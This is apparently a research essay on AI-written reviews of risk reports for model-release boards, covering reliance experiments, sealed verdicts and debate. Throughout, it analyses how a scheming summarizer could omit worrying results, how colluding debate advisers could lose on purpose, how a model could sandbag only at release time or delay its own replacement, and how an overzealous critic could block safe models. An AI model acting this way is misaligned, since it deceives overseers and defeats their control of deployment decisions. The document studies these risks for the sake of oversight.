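These events make the reviews poor evidence about risk, but they don't prove the reviews wrong, because a fair account of the evidence in July could leave out what the company learned in August. Anthropic itself had given a more useful general warning in its April risk report for Mythos Preview, where it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and said that the same standard of rigor wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

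### What human reviewers judged

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. To test a possible accountability process, Anthropic (2025) asked two groups of human reviewers to assess the report, and published both reviews. The reviewers were its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both endorsed the overall conclusion about risk but criticized some of the arguments and evidence.

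METR was less favorable about a later report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research and development was very low. METR received non-public materials and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

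A Claude model that compared the same section with internal discussions might have called it a fair summary, perhaps correctly. Staff can describe their reasoning candidly and still have too little evidence for their conclusion. METR's verdict is more useful for a deployment decision because a board needs to know whether the evidence supports the claim about risk. The outside experts who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini asked the same kind of question and also found important parts of the argument weakly supported.

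The human and AI reviewers judged different documents and answered different questions, so these cases don't show that people are stricter or more perceptive reviewers than AI models. In a fair comparison, a model would receive METR's materials and question, but not METR's answer.

AI reviewers are faster than human reviewers. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for the pilot report on August 20, 2025, and finalized it 67 days later, when the models it covered were already in use. The Claude reviews take place in the final stage of writing a system card, while there is still time to change the text. A slower human review may be more thorough but come too late to affect the release.

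### Claude models on both sides of the evidence

Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5 and also helped produce the evidence for it. In the main behavioral test, two AI investigators put Mythos 5 through about 2,900 sessions of simulated situations, and Mythos Preview scored how Mythos 5 behaved. One investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 trained without the usual safeguards, and the other was Mythos 5 itself.

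Models from one family may share assumptions about what counts as bad behavior. If Mythos Preview didn't recognize some kind of manipulation as a problem, as the judge it would give sessions containing it low scores for concern, and staff would probably have no reason to discuss them. As the reviewer, it would then find that the assessment matched the discussions, so both favorable judgments would come from the same mistake.

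Anthropic checked whether the choice of investigator mattered. The two investigators' results generally agreed, and switching between them would not have reversed any significant difference between models. But Mythos Preview judged both investigators' sessions, so this agreement can't show what it missed as a judge.

Other parts of the assessment are more independent. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Using another company's model as a reviewer might also add some independence, although errors are correlated across model families too. But few developers would want to give a competitor's model access to their internal Slack, so the reviewer with the most access is likely to come from the same family as the model it is judging.

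Anthropic also uses Claude models as summarizers at an earlier stage, without asking them for an overall verdict. To look for unexpected behavior by Mythos 5 during training, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools running on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 condensed them by *recursive summarization* (summarizing pieces of a text, then summarizing the summaries) and rated each summary for how surprising or concerning the behavior was. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. Anthropic used this method to inspect more than a million transcripts for Opus 5.

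The method can reveal unflattering facts about a Claude model. It found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. But the ratings depend on the summaries, so a worrying detail can't raise a rating if the summary omits it. If each round of summarizing kept such a detail 90% of the time, three rounds would keep it 73% of the time. Anthropic could estimate how often summaries actually lose such details by having people read a random sample of the full transcripts whose summaries looked unremarkable.

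## Procedures that delay, conceal or oppose the verdict

Anthropic's staff could tell that one Claude review was too favorable because they could compare its verdict with its list of concerns. Staff can make that comparison even if the board never sees the verdict. A developer could therefore ask the summarizer for a verdict for auditors to check, and still try to limit the verdict's influence on the board. The developer could have board members vote before they read the verdict, withhold it from them, or assign another adviser to argue the opposite.

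### Voting before reading the verdict

Each board member reads the page of findings and records a provisional vote with a reason. The members then read the verdict and vote again, and auditors keep both votes. If two members switch from "delay" to "approve" and neither can name a finding they had overlooked, they probably switched because of the verdict itself.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar procedure with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing* because they push people to think before they defer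 to the AI. The three did not differ significantly, so the table pools them. It shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row is a calculation from the other two.)

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did 41 points worse than people with no AI. Cognitive forcing cut the gap to 22 points, removing about half of the over-reliance. But people also seem to have rejected more good advice, so overall accuracy barely changed.

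Rejecting good advice matters for safety because the advice could be an honest "do not approve". If the figures carried over to a board, which is a big assumption, forcing would gain 19 points when the summarizer was wrong about an unsafe model and lose 5 when it was right. On those figures, forcing would reduce false approvals only if the summarizer was wrong about more than roughly one unsafe model in five.

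In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by revealing them in stages. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation then made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

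These participants also left a lot of good advice unused, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show how much that requirement mattered. In a second experiment by the same researchers, nobody had to answer first, and people with the AI's advice scored 29 to 36 points higher than people without it. The puzzles and participants differed, but this is what we'd expect if committing to an answer makes people cling to it.

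Answering first doesn't always protect people from bad advice, though. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%), and when it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. The medical providers in the trauma experiment rarely followed bad advice, perhaps because they knew the subject better.

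In all these experiments, people formed their first answer from material the AI hadn't chosen, such as a photograph or a puzzle. A board, by contrast, would base its provisional vote on a page the summarizer wrote. A scheming summarizer could influence that vote by leaving out two of the three worrying results. Even if the page only left members undecided, the verdict could then sway them more easily. The procedure is much stronger if someone else chooses the findings, or if a script checks that every worrying result is on the page.

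### Sealing the verdict

In this procedure, the summarizer writes two documents. The first is a page for the board with no overall conclusion. The second gives a verdict, the reasons for it and a list of the results the summarizer rated most worrying. A script locks the second document away, the board votes using only the page, and auditors open the verdict before the release takes effect. In a stricter version, the board never learns the verdict.

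None of the provisional-answer experiments tests concealing the verdict, because all of them revealed the AI's advice before people gave a final answer. A verdict that the board can't see or guess has no direct influence on its vote, but it's uncertain how much auditors would learn from it.

In the forty-result example, they could find any of these combinations:

| Board's vote | Sealed verdict | What auditors can infer |
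|---|---|---|
| Approve | Do not approve | The page probably omitted or played down something the summarizer considered serious, but perhaps not deliberately |
| Delay | Approve | The summarizer weighed the worrying results differently, relied on results the board didn't see, or favors the model |
| Approve | Approve | Very little, because the board's vote came from the summarizer's own page |
| Delay | Do not approve | The page conveyed at least some of the summarizer's concerns |

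Unsealing the summarizer's verdict is most useful when the verdict is "do not approve" and the board has already approved, because the discovery can stop a release. A careless summarizer might produce this mismatch if it noticed the deleted log but left it out of the summary for lack of space. A schemer that wanted approval would have no reason to recommend against it, so the check is better at catching bad summaries than schemers.

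A sealed "approve" when the board has voted to delay is weaker evidence of scheming. Suppose an honest summarizer would recommend approval in 20% of the cases where the board delays, and a schemer would in all of them. One mismatch then multiplies the odds of scheming by five, raising a 10% probability to 36%. Three independent mismatches would raise it to 93%, but a company might wait years for those unless auditors also planted cases. Auditors could learn more from a single case by asking independent reviewers to judge all forty results.

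Sealing the verdict could also discourage the summarizer from slanting the page. But in the invented example with two possible pages and no verdict, omitting two worrying results raises approvals from 35 boards in 100 to 50. This 15-point gain exceeds the schemer's 12-point threshold, so the schemer omits the results, and sealing the verdict works no better in this example than banning it.

But the sealed document gives auditors a second account to compare with the page. The schemer must either mention the deleted log in the sealed document, which exposes its omission from the page, or leave it out of a list that was supposed to include it. If the added risk raised the schemer's threshold above 15 points, it would write the candid page and only 35 boards would approve. That is fewer than with an open verdict, which produced 55 approvals in one version of the example and 45 in the other.

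The developer also has to decide what happens when the board's decision and the sealed verdict disagree. If every disagreement sends the decision back to the board, members may start trying to guess the summarizer's verdict, which would give it back some influence. A safer rule reopens the decision only when the board has approved and the sealed verdict is "do not approve". A schemer can't use that rule to get a model released, although one trying to block its own replacement could use it to delay the release.

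### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. In a deployment debate, one adviser would argue for approval and the other against it, and both could quote any of the forty results. The adviser arguing against approval would have a strong incentive to quote the deleted log.

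The best-known evidence for debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. The AI advisers had the full text, and a program marked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In consultancy, human judges most often went wrong by failing to get the key quotations out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and a board reading a slanted summary would have the same problem.

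Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks tested. Debate clearly improved on judges answering unaided only when the advisers had a text that the judges couldn't see, and even then judges did better if they read the text themselves.

The same researchers also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, as a summarizer does when it gives a verdict. Judges believed a lone adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers.

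*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most findings in favor of debate come from experiments that deny the judge the source material. This is a reasonable objection to debate as a general method, but it applies less to a board that can't read forty results and the transcripts behind them, because the board must also judge without the source material.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions, then talked to a chatbot that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve overall accuracy, but it did make people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The opposed write-ups that Jain and colleagues tested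 didn't improve overall accuracy either.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the people who saw debates started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though its drop was not statistically significant.

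The gap between 57.6% and the 88% from 2024 may be partly because these debaters had no hidden text to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side can invent a story. A developer could avoid this by having a script check every quoted result against the score files.

Carro and colleagues also found that the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate, but discussion among the judges did not improve it further. A board might therefore benefit from voting by secret ballot before its members talk.

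Debate is also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted judgments toward that side by 8.6 percentage points. This figure probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge.

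Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story always had the same speaking order, so some of this gap may reflect which stories were harder. A board can still easily guard against a possible order effect by giving half its members the case for approval first and the other half the case against. It could also ask members to cite the findings behind their votes. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

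### When both advisers want approval

Debate relies on each adviser trying to win. If both want the model released, the one arguing against approval can lose on purpose. It might lead with the low weapons score, accept the reply that the test was faulty, and never mention the deleted log. To the board, this would look like a fair debate in which the critic found nothing serious, which could be more reassuring than a single recommendation.

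Suppose a sincere critic finds a strong objection to 90% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is safe rise eightfold, so a board that was 30% confident the model was safe should become 77% confident. If there is a 10% chance that the advisers are colluding, and colluding advisers never raise a strong objection, the board's confidence should rise only to 65%. With a 30% chance of collusion, it should rise only to 50%.

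Most debate experiments use two copies of one model, which seem to argue sincerely because they have no shared stake in the outcome. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. In the theory of advice from several experts, a second expert with the same bias as the first adds nothing.

Debate training may help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The model learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, but adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. Training also improved accuracy when prompts told the model to act misaligned, so the reward for winning overrode the instruction. But a schemer may hold its own goal more firmly than one it got from a prompt, and it might argue sincerely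 in training and deliberately lose the debate only when a real release was at stake.

An overzealous critic is also a problem. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. On a deployment board, such a critic could block safe models as easily as unsafe ones.

The simplest protection against collusion is to have a person or a different, preferably older, model argue against approval. Auditors can also stage debates about models they know to be unsafe and check whether the critic raises the planted problems. These procedures would be new to most developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar oversight methods in production.

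### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision aids present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, which an explanation then merely defends. He compares two imaginary friends: Bluster, who always tells you the right decision and justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it. When an audience of more than 100 people chose between them, only three preferred Bluster. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, likewise argues that reasoning tools should be "pre-conclusive", leaving the conclusion to the person.

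For the forty results, such a page might have separate columns for releasing the model, limiting it to internal use and delaying it. The three worrying results would probably appear under delay, where a board member looking for reasons to wait would find them. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions made by accountable people who have time to explore the options. Deployment decisions fit that description well, except that the people making them may not have enough time.

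But if one summarizer writes every column, a schemer can write a strong case for release and a feeble one for delay. The developer can assign the columns to different authors, but this creates a written debate, with the same risk of collusion.

The other objection is that readers under pressure will want a conclusion anyway. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) accepts that Miller's approach takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, but says the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

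A board member short of time might count the entries in each column, or paste the page into a chatbot and ask whether to approve. The chatbot's answer would influence the member as much as any other verdict, and auditors would have no record of it. A developer that expects this could offer its own recorded verdict after the provisional vote, so that members have less reason to get one elsewhere.
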